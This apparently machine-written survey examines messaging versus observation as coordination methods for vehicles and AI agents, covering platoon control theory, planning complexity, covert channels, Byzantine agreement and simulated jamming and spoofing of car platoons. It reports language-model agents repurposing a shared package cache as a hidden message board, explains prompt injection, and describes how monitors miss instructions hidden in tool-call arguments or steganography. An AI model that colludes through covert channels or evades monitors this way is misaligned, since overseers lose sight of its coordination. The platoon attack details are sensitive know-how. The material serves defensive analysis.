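# Messaging versus observation as ways for AI agents to coordinate, and what each exposes to attack

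## What messaging and observation mean, and what an attacker can reach

Agents that share a road, a market or a piece of work have to coordinate their actions. They can do this by sending each other messages, or by observing what the others do and acting on that. An agent here is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, from a car with automated speed control to a program built on a large language model. Messages usually allow closer coordination, but an adversary can forge, block or overhear them. An adversary can also fool an agent that only observes, though the means and consequences are different.

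A car following another can rely on observation alone or add messaging. With adaptive cruise control (ACC), the following car uses only its own sensors. In *Resilient Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control for Autonomous Vehicles Using Machine Learning* (2021), radar or laser-based lidar measures the gap and the speed of the car in front, on-board sensors measure the follower's own speed and acceleration, and the controller computes from these how hard to accelerate or brake. Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) also uses the front car's intended acceleration, which that car sends by radio.

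The extra number matters because radar cannot measure acceleration. *Using Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC) to Form High-Performance Vehicle Streams* (Shladover, Nowakowski and Lu, 2014) explains that the follower has to estimate it from changes in the speed difference, and that the estimate is late and noisy. By radio, the follower can receive the braking command about a tenth of a second after the leader's system issues it, before the leader has slowed measurably. Without radio, the lag adds up along a line of cars, because the third car can detect what the first did only from the behaviour of the second. If each car takes 1.5 seconds to sense, compute and respond, the fourth car responds 4.5 seconds after the first one acts. (Engineers call a line "string stable" if a disturbance shrinks as it passes from car to car towards the back.) No sensor on the follower can show a fault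 in the car ahead, the limits of its brakes or a manoeuvre it is about to make.

The radio link is an example of explicit messaging, in which one agent deliberately sends data to another over a channel made for coordination. ACC is observation-only coordination, in which each agent acts on what it perceives of the others and the world, and receives no messages. A CACC car still has its radar, so the comparison is between observation alone and observation plus messages. The message channel gives an attacker a new way in and leaves the existing ones open, although messages can also help expose false sensor data. The car can keep operating if the channel fails. Shladover and colleagues describe a controller by the Dutch engineer Jeroen Ploeg that goes back to estimating the leader's acceleration from radar when the link drops. A fallback is this kind of switch to observation-only operation when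 messages are missing or look unreliable.

### Intent, or the presence of a channel

Breazeal, Kidd and colleagues (2005), in *Effects of Nonverbal Communication on Efficiency and Robustness in Human-Robot Teamwork*, instead distinguish types of communication by intent. They call communication explicit when the sender intends to share specific information, as when a robot nods in answer to a question. Implicit communication is information inherent in behaviour that nobody set out to convey, as when a person sees where the robot is looking and works out what it is attending to.

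Researchers adopted this definition in multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), the training of several agents by trial and error in a shared environment. It fits badly there because it is hard to say what a trained network intends. Grupen, Lee and Selman (2022), in *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling*, point out that testing for intent would require ascribing human-like mental states to the agents. They instead study implicit signals, by which they mean the information that an agent's physical position gives to its teammates. The term can also cover any ordinary behaviour that informs those who watch it, intended or not.

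Their example has two pursuers chasing an evader. Write q₁, q₂ and qₑ for the three positions at time t. A pursuer that only watches chooses its next move from the observation

o₁(t) = [q₁(t), q₂(t), qₑ(t)].

With explicit communication, each pursuer also emits a message at every step, and its partner's observation grows by one entry:

o₁(t) = [q₁(t), q₂(t), qₑ(t), m₂(t−1)],

where m₂(t−1) is whatever the second pursuer chose to send one step earlier. Nobody has to settle what either pursuer meant. An experimenter can delete m₂ and see what the team loses. An attacker, for the same reason, can alter m₂ while every pursuer stays exactly where it is, whereas falsifying q₂ means moving a pursuer or corrupting a sensor.

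### Traces in a shared environment

Some coordination falls between messaging and observation. Capiluppi and Segala (2012), in *Modelling Implicit Communication in Multi-Agent Systems with Hybrid Input/Output Automata*, imagine two cars on sand that must not collide. The cars could signal to each other, or each could look at the ruts the other has left in the sand. The ruts are environmental traces, which are changes left in a shared environment that other agents later read. A file, a price or a mark can also be an environmental trace.

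Biologists call this mechanism stigmergy, a term Pierre-Paul Grassé coined in 1959 for the way termites build. One termite drops a pellet of mud, which prompts the next to drop another beside it. *Ledger-State Stigmergy* (Paredes García, 2026) adopts an existing general scheme with four parts: an agent, a medium, a trace, and a rule that links the trace to later action. It also keeps an older distinction between traces that are the work itself, such as a half-built column that invites completion, and separate markers that carry information, such as a pheromone trail. Responding to a half-built column is close to plain observation, while leaving a marker is close to sending a message, except that the marker has no addressee and stays in place until something removes it.

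Prices work this way. Paredes García explains that on an automated blockchain exchange, a large trade pushes the local price away from the outside market. A trading bot detects the gap and trades against it, which moves the price again. The two traders never message each other, and neither needs to know the other exists. Unlike pheromone, which evaporates, a blockchain entry persists unless someone has written a rule for its expiry, so a stale or false entry can keep prompting action for a long time.

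The boundary blurs further when agents use ordinary actions as a code. In *Learning to Communicate Through Implicit Communication Channels*, Wang, Chen and Zhang (2024) train agents for tasks such as the cooperative card game Hanabi to encode messages in a subset of their moves, with a mapping that turns the moves back into information. The agents use this code to inform one another, although no one gave them a separate channel for doing so. Wang and colleagues call the moves an implicit channel, while Grupen and colleagues would count such a code as explicit communication without words.

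Wittner (2026), in *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, notes that an agent reading its environment must learn which changes other agents made as signals and which are side effects of their work. Signals and side effects are also hard to separate in people, who change their facial expressions when they know that someone is watching. Campos and Adorno (2024), who give that example in *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications*, base the distinction on the receiver instead. They call communication explicit if the receiver can interpret it directly and implicit if the receiver has to infer its meaning.

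A medium can also change its role while in use. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, describe a July 2026 case in which agents in supposedly separate OpenAI test environments shared a cache of software packages. The agents noticed the paths that other agents had fetched, and turned part of the cache into a message board. They had moved from observing traces of ordinary work to messaging, though the cache was not officially meant for that.

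### The same distinction for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a large language model that takes actions through tools, often alongside other such agents. In *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe explicit messaging as the dominant way for agents to coordinate, which they attribute to its transparency, controllability and fit with teams that have fixed roles. The agents send each other task instructions, intermediate results and feedback, sometimes as free text and sometimes as formal documents such as design specifications.

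Agents that coordinate by observation read what other agents leave behind. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives shared documents, code repositories, annotations and task queues as examples. The coding agents in *Instant Software Factories* (2026) work through a shared board, problem reports and proposed code changes, and their only memory between runs is what is on the board. The problem reports are markers written for others to read, whereas the code changes are the work itself. Agents can also observe each other's actions more directly. *Beyond Self-Talk* (2025) cites diplomacy simulations in which an agent's moves reveal its negotiating position, and warns that other agents may misjudge such signals or read too much into them.

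The comparison with cars is weaker here because a language-model agent reads text, which can contain instructions. A radar reading can be wrong, but it can't contain an instruction. In a prompt injection attack, someone places text where the agent will read it, written so that the agent obeys it as an instruction. This is why the agents in *Instant Software Factories* must ignore instructions in retrieved content. Even without a message channel, a language-model agent may still follow an attacker's instructions, so being "observation-only" protects it less than it protects a car that follows by radar.

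### Who attacks, and from where

A system's attack surface is the set of all points where an adversary can influence, read or disrupt it. The points an adversary can reach depend first on its credentials. An outsider has none, while an insider is a legitimate member that is malicious or compromised. *Beyond the Dolev-Yao Model* (2016) notes that hacking or malware can turn a regular participant into such an insider.

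In vehicle networks, each car signs its messages with a cryptographic key, and receivers discard messages without a valid signature. Van der Heijden, Dietzel and colleagues (2016) stress in *Survey on Misbehavior Detection in Cooperative Intelligent Transportation Systems* that this excludes only outsiders. A signature shows which key signed a message, not whether the content is true. An attacker who owns a car may extract its key. Even if tamper-proof hardware guards the key, the attacker can feed false sensor readings into the car's internal network, and the hardware will sign messages based on them.

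Van der Heijden and colleagues leave eavesdropping out of their survey of detection methods because an eavesdropper only listens, which produces nothing to detect. They add that designers of vehicle messages do not treat secrecy as a major requirement, since neighbouring cars are supposed to use the data. The remaining adversary needs no credentials or equipment and simply misbehaves where others can see, like a driver who brakes hard for no reason or a trader who moves a price so that others will react.

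Spoofing makes a receiver accept false data as real, either a message sent under another's identity or a fake sensor reading. False data injection puts untrue content in an otherwise valid message. Jamming blocks a channel so that messages do not arrive. On the road, an attacker needs little more than a transmitter and the published radio standard to do this. In a Sybil attack, one attacker uses several identities, for instance to make an empty road look full. Recruiting an agent means making it serve the attacker's purpose.

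| Attack | Against explicit messages | Against observed conduct | Against environmental traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoof | Outsider, if messages carry no signature; otherwise the attacker needs a valid key | Outsider who can aim a false signal at a sensor | Anyone who can write under another's name |
| Inject false data | Insider | No direct counterpart, as there is no message | Anyone with write access |
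| Jam | Outsider within radio range | Outsider who can blind a sensor | Anyone who can delete or bury entries |
| Overhear | Eavesdropper in range, unless encryption hides the content | Anyone with a view of the agents | Anyone with read access, even much later |
| Deceive by conduct | Works on agents that also watch, as most do | Anyone in view | Anyone whose actions leave traces |
| Recruit | Insider who instructs or persuades a peer | Conduct that others learn to go along with | Prompt injection in a file that an agent reads |

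Attacks can cross from one column to another. *V2X Misbehavior and Collective Perception Service* (2021) distinguishes direct attackers from indirect ones, who reach their target through something else, and gives the example of a sensor attack that corrupts a shared message. Such attacks are a particular concern for collaborative perception, in which vehicles share sensor data or detections so that each detects more than it could alone. The attacker fools one car's sensors, and that car, which is not itself compromised, then sends the error to others in a message with a valid signature.

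Sometimes the agents themselves are the adversary. They may collude, meaning they coordinate against a third party's interests. Collusion is explicit if they communicate an agreement and tacit if they reach the same result without one. Closing a message channel can hinder explicit collusion, but it doesn't prevent tacit collusion because that doesn't depend on messages.

### What to weigh

Whether a message channel is worth having depends on five quantities. One is the performance gain, which is how much better the agents do on the same task with messages than without them. The fair baseline is a team designed to work by observation, because taking messages away from a team built around them understates how well agents can do without messages.

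How easy an attack is depends on access, equipment and knowledge, and is a poor guide to how much harm the attack does if it succeeds. That harm can depend on the performance that messages made possible. Van der Heijden and colleagues describe a platoon, a line of vehicles driving close together, that receives a false report that one of its members is braking. The others respond at once and may collide. The platoon uses a radio link so that its vehicles can keep short gaps, which leave little room for a mistake.

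How far an attack spreads depends heavily on the medium. A feint reaches whoever is watching, and a radio message reaches whoever is in range. Wibowo and Polyzos (2025) warn in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* that a single malicious write to an environment shared by many language-model agents can reach all of them at once. In conversation, a compromised agent can persuade its peers to accept an error, which they may then repeat to others.

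Lastly, messaging and observation differ in whether an overseer can read the exchange. Plain-language messages leave a log that a person or another program can check. The log may still be misleading. Wibowo and Polyzos note that a monitor that scans only the chat will miss instructions hidden in the arguments of a tool call, and they discuss steganography, the hiding of messages inside innocent text. Agents that coordinate by watching each other leave no exchange to read, so their overseer must infer who is responding to whom from their behavior alone, much as the agents themselves do.

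## What can be proved about coordinating with and without messages

How much messages can improve coordination is partly a mathematical question, with an exact answer for some simplified teams. A proof covers every system that meets its assumptions, so applying one mostly means checking whether a real team meets them.

### Why a line of cars needs more than radar

Suppose each car in a line tries to stay a fixed distance L behind the one in front. Number the cars from the front, and write xᵢ, vᵢ and aᵢ for the position, speed and acceleration of car i. Its spacing error, the amount by which its gap is too long, is

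eᵢ = xᵢ₋₁ − xᵢ − L.

Engineers use a transfer function, T, to track how an error passes down a line of cars. Its magnitude, |T|, is the factor by which an oscillation of a given frequency grows or shrinks from one gap to the next. Van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl (2017), in *Analyzing Attacks on Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC)*, call a line string stable if |T| is at most 1 at every frequency. If |T| is 1.1 at some frequency, an oscillation at that frequency is 2.6 times as large ten cars later.

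A car that senses only the car ahead can respond to the spacing error and to the difference in speed, for instance by accelerating at

aᵢ = k eᵢ + c (vᵢ₋₁ − vᵢ),

where k and c are positive numbers that the designer chooses. If every car follows this rule and responds instantly, then

|T|² = (k² + c²ω²) / ((k − ω²)² + c²ω²).

The numerator of this fraction is larger than the denominator whenever ω² is below 2k, so slow oscillations grow from car to car whatever the designer chooses. Setting k to zero would stop the growth, but then the car would no longer correct its distance.

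A cleverer rule doesn't help if it is linear, meaning that doubling the inputs doubles the response. Van der Heijden and colleagues take this impossibility result from the control engineer Rajesh Rajamani, and Peter Seiler, Aniruddha Pant and Karl Hedrick published a general proof in 2004. The proof relies on the requirement that a car holding a fixed distance have no lasting error when the car ahead drives at a steady speed. For any such car, a certain weighted sum of the logarithm of |T| over all frequencies can't be negative. No car can follow very fast oscillations, so |T| is below 1 at high frequencies and must exceed 1 at some other frequency.

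The usual cure is to let the gap grow with speed. If the target distance is L + h vᵢ, where h is a time gap in seconds, the same rule gives a string-stable line exactly when

kh² + 2ch ≥ 2.

With k = 0.25 and c = 1, the time gap h must be at least 0.9 seconds, which is 27 metres at 108 km/h. The new term makes each car respond to its own speed over the road as well as to the car ahead, and this damps the oscillation. Real engines and brakes respond late, and under a standard control law the time gap must be at least twice that lag. Longer gaps take up more road, and *Detecting Injection Attacks on Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (Iorio, Risso and colleagues, 2019) gives the long gaps at highway speeds as one reason for adding radio.

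Now let the car ahead send its acceleration by radio, and let the follower add that number to its own command:

aᵢ = aᵢ₋₁ + k eᵢ + c (vᵢ₋₁ − vᵢ).

With no delay, the follower copies the car ahead, so |T| is exactly 1 and a disturbance neither grows nor shrinks. Any radio delay pushes |T| slightly above 1 at low frequencies, so fixed-distance controllers usually take data from the leader too. Van der Heijden and colleagues simulate one that receives speed and acceleration from both the leader and the car directly ahead. Adding a term q(v₀ − vᵢ) to the command, where v₀ is the leader's speed, damps oscillations much as the time gap did. But this term vanishes once all the cars travel at the same speed, so the gap needn't grow with speed.

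Ploeg's controller keeps a time gap h and needs data only from the car directly ahead. In the ideal case it gives |T| = 1/√(1 + h²ω²), which is below 1 for any h above zero at every frequency ω above zero. In practice, radio delay sets the shortest workable gap, which has to be found through simulations and road trials.

The theorem's limit depends on what information a car has, whether it comes from a sensor or a radio. A sensor that could measure the leader's speed directly would help as much as the radio message does, while a radio that sent only the distance to the car ahead would not help. The proofs also assume that the cars are identical, that the brakes can always deliver the commanded braking, and that the data has not been falsified. The braking assumption fails in an emergency stop. If the data is falsified, the error changes the follower's command by its full size, because the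 rule above passes aᵢ₋₁ straight into that command.

### How hard it is to plan for agents that see different things

Computer scientists have also asked how hard it is to find the best rules for a team. Their standard model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. The world is in one of a finite number of states. At each step every agent chooses an action, and the state and all the actions together determine the team's shared reward and the probability of each next state. Each agent then receives its own observation, which may reveal only part of the state. An agent's policy assigns an action to every sequence of observations it could have received. The planner, who knows all the probabilities, has to decide whether some set of policies, one per agent, earns an expected total reward of at least K in a fixed number of steps.

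Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013, originally 2000) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that this problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and a complete problem is as hard as any in the class. No algorithm can therefore solve every case in polynomial time, and this result does not depend on an unproved conjecture. An exact algorithm will probably need doubly exponential time in the worst case. Even over ten steps, an agent with two possible observations and two actions can have 2,046 different histories, and so 2²⁰⁴⁶ policies.

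A single agent with a partial view has just as many policies, but it can reduce its history to a probability for each state of the world and plan from these probabilities. They aren't enough for a team member, because what its teammates do next depends on what they have seen, and it doesn't know what that was.

The proof uses a tiling puzzle. The planner receives a set of tile types, rules about which tiles may lie next to each other, and a board with exponentially many squares. The environment picks two squares at random and shows one to each agent, and each agent names a tile for its own square. The team loses a point if the two tiles break a rule, for example if the squares are neighbours and the tiles don't match, or if both agents saw the same square and named different tiles. Because neither agent knows where the other's square is, they can be sure of never losing a point only if both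 follow the same valid tiling of the whole board, and deciding whether such a tiling exists is NEXP-complete. If the agents could tell each other their squares before choosing, they would only have to find two tiles that fit.

Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, proved a general version of this. Their model adds messages that carry no penalty and arrive instantly and correctly. If each agent sends everything it observes at every step, no other way of communicating, including silence and lying, can do better, because agents that know all the observations can work out what messages they would have exchanged under any other policy and act as they would have under it. The planner can therefore assume full disclosure, which gives the team one pool of observations and one combined action at each step and makes it mathematically a single agent.

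| What the agents can observe | Messages absent or costly | Free messages |
|---|---|---|
| Even together, only part of the state | NEXP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Together, the whole state | NEXP-complete | P-complete |
| Each alone, the whole state | P-complete | P-complete |
| Nothing | NP-complete | NP-complete |

P-complete problems have polynomial-time algorithms, and PSPACE-complete problems are as hard as planning for one agent with a partial view. Free messages make planning easier only when the agents have different information. If every agent can see everything, or none can see anything, they have nothing useful to tell one another.

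If messages have any cost, the reduction fails in the worst case. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) explain in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* that the cost could be so high that the best team stays silent, so the planner still has to solve the problem in which agents send no messages. They count bandwidth, the work of computing what to send, and the risk of revealing information to competitors as costs. The problem is easier, NP-complete, for some teams whose members don't affect one another's surroundings or observations. They give the example of robots exploring separate patches of ground.

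These are worst-case results about optimal plans, so they don't show how well a particular team will do with rules that are merely good. Goldman and Zilberstein do, however, cite a proof that even approximating the best plan is as hard in the worst case. The assumption least likely to hold for real agents is that they share a reward. Honesty is the best policy in Pynadath and Tambe's model because every member wants the same thing. A compromised member wants something else, and the planner's pool of observations will include whatever that member chooses to report.

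Goldman and Zilberstein also prove that a model with messages can be rewritten as one without them. They add one bit to the state of the world. While the bit is 1, each agent acts by naming its latest observation, and the other agent observes that action. Mathematically, a message is just an action that another agent can see and that changes nothing else, so the model need not distinguish sending from acting.

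### Signalling through ordinary moves

Most actions do change something else, so using them as signals sacrifices some performance. Olivier Gossner, Penélope Hernández and Abraham Neyman calculated how much for one game in *Online Matching Pennies* (2003). Nature tosses a fair coin every round. Alice knows the whole sequence in advance and Bob doesn't. In each round both name heads or tails at the same moment, and the team scores a point only if both are right. Afterwards each sees the toss and the other's choice. They can agree on a strategy before Alice learns the sequence, but they can't send messages once play begins.

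If Alice plays the right answer every time, Bob has to guess, and the team averages 0.5 points a round. Alice can do better by using every other round to show Bob the next answer. In round one she plays the answer to round two, and Bob guesses. Each has a 1/2 chance of being right in round one, so both are right, and the team scores, with probability 1/4. In round two Alice plays the right answer and Bob copies what she played in round one, so both are right. The average is (1/4 + 1)/2 = 0.625 points a round.

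They can improve on this because Alice is free to play anything in a round that Bob will get wrong, since the team can't score in it anyway. They can divide the game into blocks of three rounds, with Bob playing the same answer throughout a block, whichever of heads and tails comes up more often in it. Three times in four he is wrong in exactly one round. Alice uses that round to signal his answer for the next block, and the team scores two points. Otherwise all three tosses are the same, and Alice has to use the last round for her signal. Her signal matches the toss half the time, so the team averages 2.5 points in these blocks. Overall the team averages about 0.71 points a round.

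Longer blocks and better codes push the average up to a limit. Cuff and Zhao (2011), in *Coordination using Implicit Communication*, derive it from information theory. Let X be the toss, A Alice's move and B Bob's move. A long-run pattern of play is achievable if

H(A | X, B) ≥ I(X; B).

The right side is the information that Bob's move contains about the toss. The left side is the uncertainty that remains about Alice's move once the toss and Bob's move are known, which limits how much she can signal. *Optimal Use of Communication Resources with Markovian Payoff Functions* (Wittur, 2018) states the same constraint in words, that Bob can't use more information than Alice sends him.

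For a fair coin, the condition is the same as requiring that X and A together have at least one bit of uncertainty given B. Let p be the share of rounds in which both players are right. The other rounds fall into three types (only Alice wrong, only Bob wrong, both wrong), and Alice has the most room to signal when these are equally common. The best p then solves

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) + (1 − p) log₂ 3 = 1,

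which gives p ≈ 0.811. Cuff and Zhao print the optimum as 0.82, but their own constraint yields the slightly lower figure. At this optimum Alice is deliberately wrong in about one round in eight, and half of those errors fall in rounds that Bob loses anyway. Bob gets about 0.45 bits a round out of her moves.

If Alice could send Bob a free message before each round, she would tell him the answer and the team would always score. So the message channel would add about 0.19 points a round for a team that has learned to signal through its moves, and 0.5 for one that hasn't.

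Cuff and Zhao show that the optimum stays the same even if Bob never sees the past tosses and doesn't learn the score until the end, although the players then need a quite different strategy. The game still makes coordination easier by assuming that Alice has perfect foresight, that both players see every move without error, and that they have agreed on a code over very long blocks. Agents that have never met have no code to start from, and a noisy view of each other's moves lowers what any code can achieve. Gossner, Hernández and Neyman's later *Optimal Use of Communication Resources* (2006) extends the analysis to a state of nature that changes over time and to communication that is costly or limited.

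### Why closing a channel does not end communication

Cuff and Zhao suggest that two trading systems could collude through the timing of their purchases and sales, and ask how much the systems could communicate without hurting their profits. Butler Lampson raised the security side of that question decades earlier, in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). A customer runs somebody else's program on private data and wants to ensure that the program can't pass the data to the program's owner. Blocking the program's messages and its access to storage isn't enough to prevent such a leak.

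The program and an accomplice on the same computer can communicate through a file that both are allowed to open, but not at the same time. The program holds the file open to signal a 1 and leaves it closed to signal a 0. The accomplice reads the bit by trying to open the file, which fails if the bit is 1. Two more files can serve as a clock to keep the pair in step. Without any shared file, the program can still signal by computing heavily or hardly at all, which the accomplice can detect from how fast its own work runs. Lampson used the term covert channel for routes like this last one, which nobody intended to carry information. Security engineers now apply it to the file method as well.

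Noise slows such a channel without closing it. If the accomplice misreads 11% of the signals, each one still carries about half a bit with good error correction. At ten signals a second, the pair could send a 256-bit cryptographic key in under a minute. The rate falls to zero only when the accomplice does no better than chance. An operator can isolate the program completely or force it to use shared resources in a fixed pattern, but both waste computing capacity, and complete isolation is no use for agents that are supposed to work together.

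The argument assumes a resource that one program can affect and another can perceive, and two programs that share a code and are both trying to communicate. It proves that a route exists, but we have to observe agents to learn whether they will find and use it. The agents in OpenAI's test environments did so when they turned a package cache into a message board. Removing the official channel still helps a defender, since it limits how much information the agents can exchange and may make each bit harder to send. But the limit has to be very tight to prevent coordination, because Bob gains so much from less than half a bit a round.

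### Agreement when some members lie

Alice never has a reason to deceive Bob. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease dropped that assumption in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). In their problem, a commander sends an order to several lieutenants, who can then exchange messages. Some of these generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors who can send anything to anyone. The loyal lieutenants must all settle on the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the commander's.

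If messages are unsigned, a team with m traitors needs at least 3m + 1 members, so three generals can't coordinate reliably if even one is a traitor. Suppose the commander tells the first lieutenant to attack, and the second lieutenant reports that it heard "retreat". The second lieutenant may be lying, in which case the first must attack, because the commander is loyal. Or the commander may be the traitor and have given two different orders. The first lieutenant receives the same messages in both cases, so it has to attack in both. By the same reasoning, a loyal second lieutenant that hears "retreat" from the commander has to retreat. So when a traitorous commander gives these two orders, one loyal lieutenant attacks and the other retreats.

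A fourth general solves the problem. Each lieutenant tells the other two what order it received, then follows the majority of the three versions it holds. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant is a traitor, each loyal lieutenant gets the true order from both the commander and the other loyal lieutenant, which makes two out of three. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they hold the same three versions and follow the same majority.

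Signatures that nobody can forge remove the need for a two-thirds majority. A lying lieutenant can no longer invent an order, because it can't produce the commander's signature on it. If the commander signs two conflicting orders, the lieutenants forward them to each other, discover the conflict and follow a rule agreed in advance, such as retreating. This works for any number of traitors, so three generals can handle one. Handling m traitors takes m + 1 rounds of messages.

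The generals can reach agreement on something false. If a traitorous commander sends everyone the same signed lie, they accept it because the protocol doesn't check whether it is true. Signatures on messages between cars don't establish that the content is true either, so Iorio and colleagues propose checking whether it is plausible. They add that an undetected sensor fault can have similar effects without an attacker.

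The bounds also depend on knowing how many traitors there could be. A Sybil attack can make that number wrong if, as van der Heijden and colleagues note, the attacker can obtain several certificates that are valid at the same time. An attacker who holds two of the four identities breaks the four-general scheme. Copies of a single language model raise a related worry, since a text that misleads one copy may mislead them all and so turn every copy into a traitor at once. Jamming breaks the assumption that messages arrive and that a general can tell when one is missing.

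Observation avoids the three-general impossibility result without signatures. The proof requires a commander who can tell different lieutenants different things, but if both lieutenants can watch the commander's own troops, they see them march the same way. Similarly, every car with a clear view of a braking car can detect the same braking, whatever that car has sent by radio. An attacker who wants two followers to perceive different things has to interfere with one of their sensors.

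## Simulated car platoons under attack

A string-stable line of cars damps disturbances only if the messages are true and arrive on time. Engineers test the effects of false, late or missing messages mostly in simulation, where crashes do no harm.

### The price of losing the radio

*Security vulnerabilities of connected vehicle streams and their impact on cooperative driving* (Amoozadeh, Raghuramu and colleagues, 2015) simulates ten cars with cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) on a straight single-lane road. Each following car receives messages sent at regular intervals, called beacons, from the car directly ahead. The first car speeds up at 1.5 m/s² to 20 m/s (72 km/h) and later slows to 5 m/s. With no attacker, the other nine follow smoothly.

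In the first attack, an adversary at the roadside picks up each beacon, changes the acceleration in it to 6 m/s² and rebroadcasts it. That is four times the highest acceleration the first car reaches, but the followers' controllers use the value without checking it. The platoon loses string stability, so the disturbance grows from car to car. The false value does the most damage when the real acceleration changes suddenly.

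In the second attack, the adversary jams the radio. The cars detect that the beacons have stopped and fall back to adaptive cruise control. At 20 m/s the gap between cars grows from 16 to 26 metres, which fits a standstill distance of 2 metres plus a time gap of 0.7 seconds with messages and 1.2 seconds without. The followers also respond more slowly when the first car changes speed, but no cars crash.

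These gaps give a rough price for the loss of messages. If every car is 5 metres long, the number of cars that pass a point in an hour is

3,600 × speed / (gap + 5).

At 20 m/s this comes to about 3,430 cars an hour with CACC and 2,320 with ACC, so jamming removes about a third of the lane's capacity. At 30 m/s, with the same time gaps, it comes to about 3,860 and 2,510. These figures assume a steady stream in which every car has a working radio, which is the best case for CACC. A CACC car behind a car without a radio has to use ACC. Steven Shladover, Dongyan Su and Xiao-Yun Lu found in *Impacts of Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control on Freeway Traffic Flow* (2012) that CACC raised capacity greatly only once a moderate to high share of cars had it, and that ACC alone was unlikely to change capacity much. A jammer that only triggers the fallback to ACC therefore leaves a road that works about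 as well as one without messaging.

Changing from the shorter gap to the longer one also slows traffic. When nine gaps each grow by 10 metres, the last car ends up 90 metres further behind the first. If the change takes 30 seconds, the last car and any traffic behind it have to drive 3 m/s slower than the first car during that time.

### What each controller takes from the radio

CACC controllers differ in the data they use. Van der Heijden and colleagues tested three of them against the same attacks in a simulated platoon of eight cars. They jammed the radio in some runs and sent false positions, speeds or accelerations in otherwise valid messages in others. Each controller was vulnerable to an easy and effective attack, though the attack was not the same for all three.

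| Controller | Data it takes from messages | False position | False speed | False acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant spacing | Speed and acceleration of the leader and of the car ahead | Not used | Exposed | Exposed |
| Ploeg | Acceleration of the car ahead | Not used | Not used | Exposed |
| Consensus | Positions and speeds of other cars | Exposed | Exposed | Not used |

The first two controllers measure the gap by radar, so false position reports don't affect them. The consensus controller moves each car toward a position that fits those reported by the other cars, so a false position report directly changes its commands. False acceleration reports have no effect on it because it doesn't use acceleration as an input.

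How badly a controller fails depends on how much weight it gives to the false number. Malik (2026), in *On the evaluation of the impact of jamming attacks*, prints the constant-spacing rule with its default settings. In the notation used earlier for the car-following rules, where eᵢ is the amount by which the gap is too long and car 0 is the leader, it is

aᵢ = 0.5 aᵢ₋₁ + 0.5 a₀ + 0.3 (vᵢ₋₁ − vᵢ) + 0.1 (v₀ − vᵢ) + 0.04 eᵢ.

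Only the last term comes from the car's own radar. Suppose the cars drive 5 metres apart and the car ahead falsely reports an acceleration of 6 m/s². The report adds 3 m/s² to the follower's commanded acceleration. The radar term adds braking as the gap closes, but even at the moment of contact it amounts to only 0.04 × 5 = 0.2 m/s². The follower crashes even though its radar measures the gap correctly, because its designers used radar for small spacing corrections and relied on radio for urgent changes in speed.

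Jamming also hurts the constant-spacing controller, for the same reason. Malik compared it with Ploeg's controller, the consensus controller and a fourth called Flatbed, under jamming that floods the channel with noise. The constant-spacing controller was the most vulnerable of the four and the consensus controller the least, which Malik attributes to the consensus controller's use of on-board sensors and of data from the whole platoon. Yet the consensus controller is the most open to a false position, so a designer who knows only that a platoon uses messages can't tell which attack to worry about.

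### When and where jamming does most harm

In one of Malik's experiments on a four-car platoon with the constant-spacing controller, 48% of the jamming runs ended in a collision. That percentage depends on the start times, durations and strengths of jamming that Malik chose to test, so it doesn't estimate the chance that a real jammer would cause a crash. Jamming did most harm if it began while the platoon was speeding up. A follower that stops receiving messages keeps acting on the last one, so it goes on accelerating even when the leader brakes. If the jamming begins while the platoon is braking, the cars at least keep acting on a command to slow down.

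Alipour-Fanid, Dabaghchian and Zeng (2017), in *Platoon Stability and Safety Analysis of Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control*, found that a platoon was more vulnerable when its lead car was slowing down, which seems to contradict Malik's result. The two are probably compatible, because Malik's result concerns when the messages stop, while theirs concerns what the leader does during the jamming. The danger arises when the last message a follower receives is "accelerate" and the leader then brakes.

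The best position for a jammer also depends on the controller. In *String Stability Analysis of Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control Under Jamming Attacks*, Alipour-Fanid, Dabaghchian and colleagues simulated a jammer on a drone above an eleven-car platoon in which each car listens only to the one ahead. At a time gap of one second, the drone made the platoon unstable when it was above the second car but not when it was above the sixth. By contrast, when Malik's group cancelled out the radio signal at one car at a time, attacks on the last of four cars caused collisions in 26% of runs, against 7% for the second car. Their controller also needs data from the leader, whose signal is weakest at the back.

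The drone simulation also suggests that messages help even under attack. Alipour-Fanid and colleagues tested each design at a few time gaps, with 1,000 random driving patterns for the lead car. ACC, which uses no radio, was unstable at 1.5 seconds and stable at 2.2. CACC without a jammer was already stable at 0.5 seconds. With the jammer above the second car, CACC was unstable at 1 second. It was stable at 1.7 seconds, still less than ACC's 2.2, provided each follower remembered the last acceleration it had received.

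So few values were tested that the real limits could be much closer together than 1.7 and 2.2 seconds. The ACC limit can be calculated. Their controller responds to the spacing error and its rate of change, and a line of such cars is string stable when kh² is at least 2, where k is the weight on the spacing error and h is the time gap. They list k as 0.5, which puts the limit at 2 seconds. The advantage at 1.7 seconds is therefore real, but smaller than the published figures suggest. It also depends on the jammer being imperfect: the drone interferes only when it senses a transmission, and some messages get through. If none did, the remembered acceleration would never change, and using it could do more harm than good.

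### When the fallback comes too late

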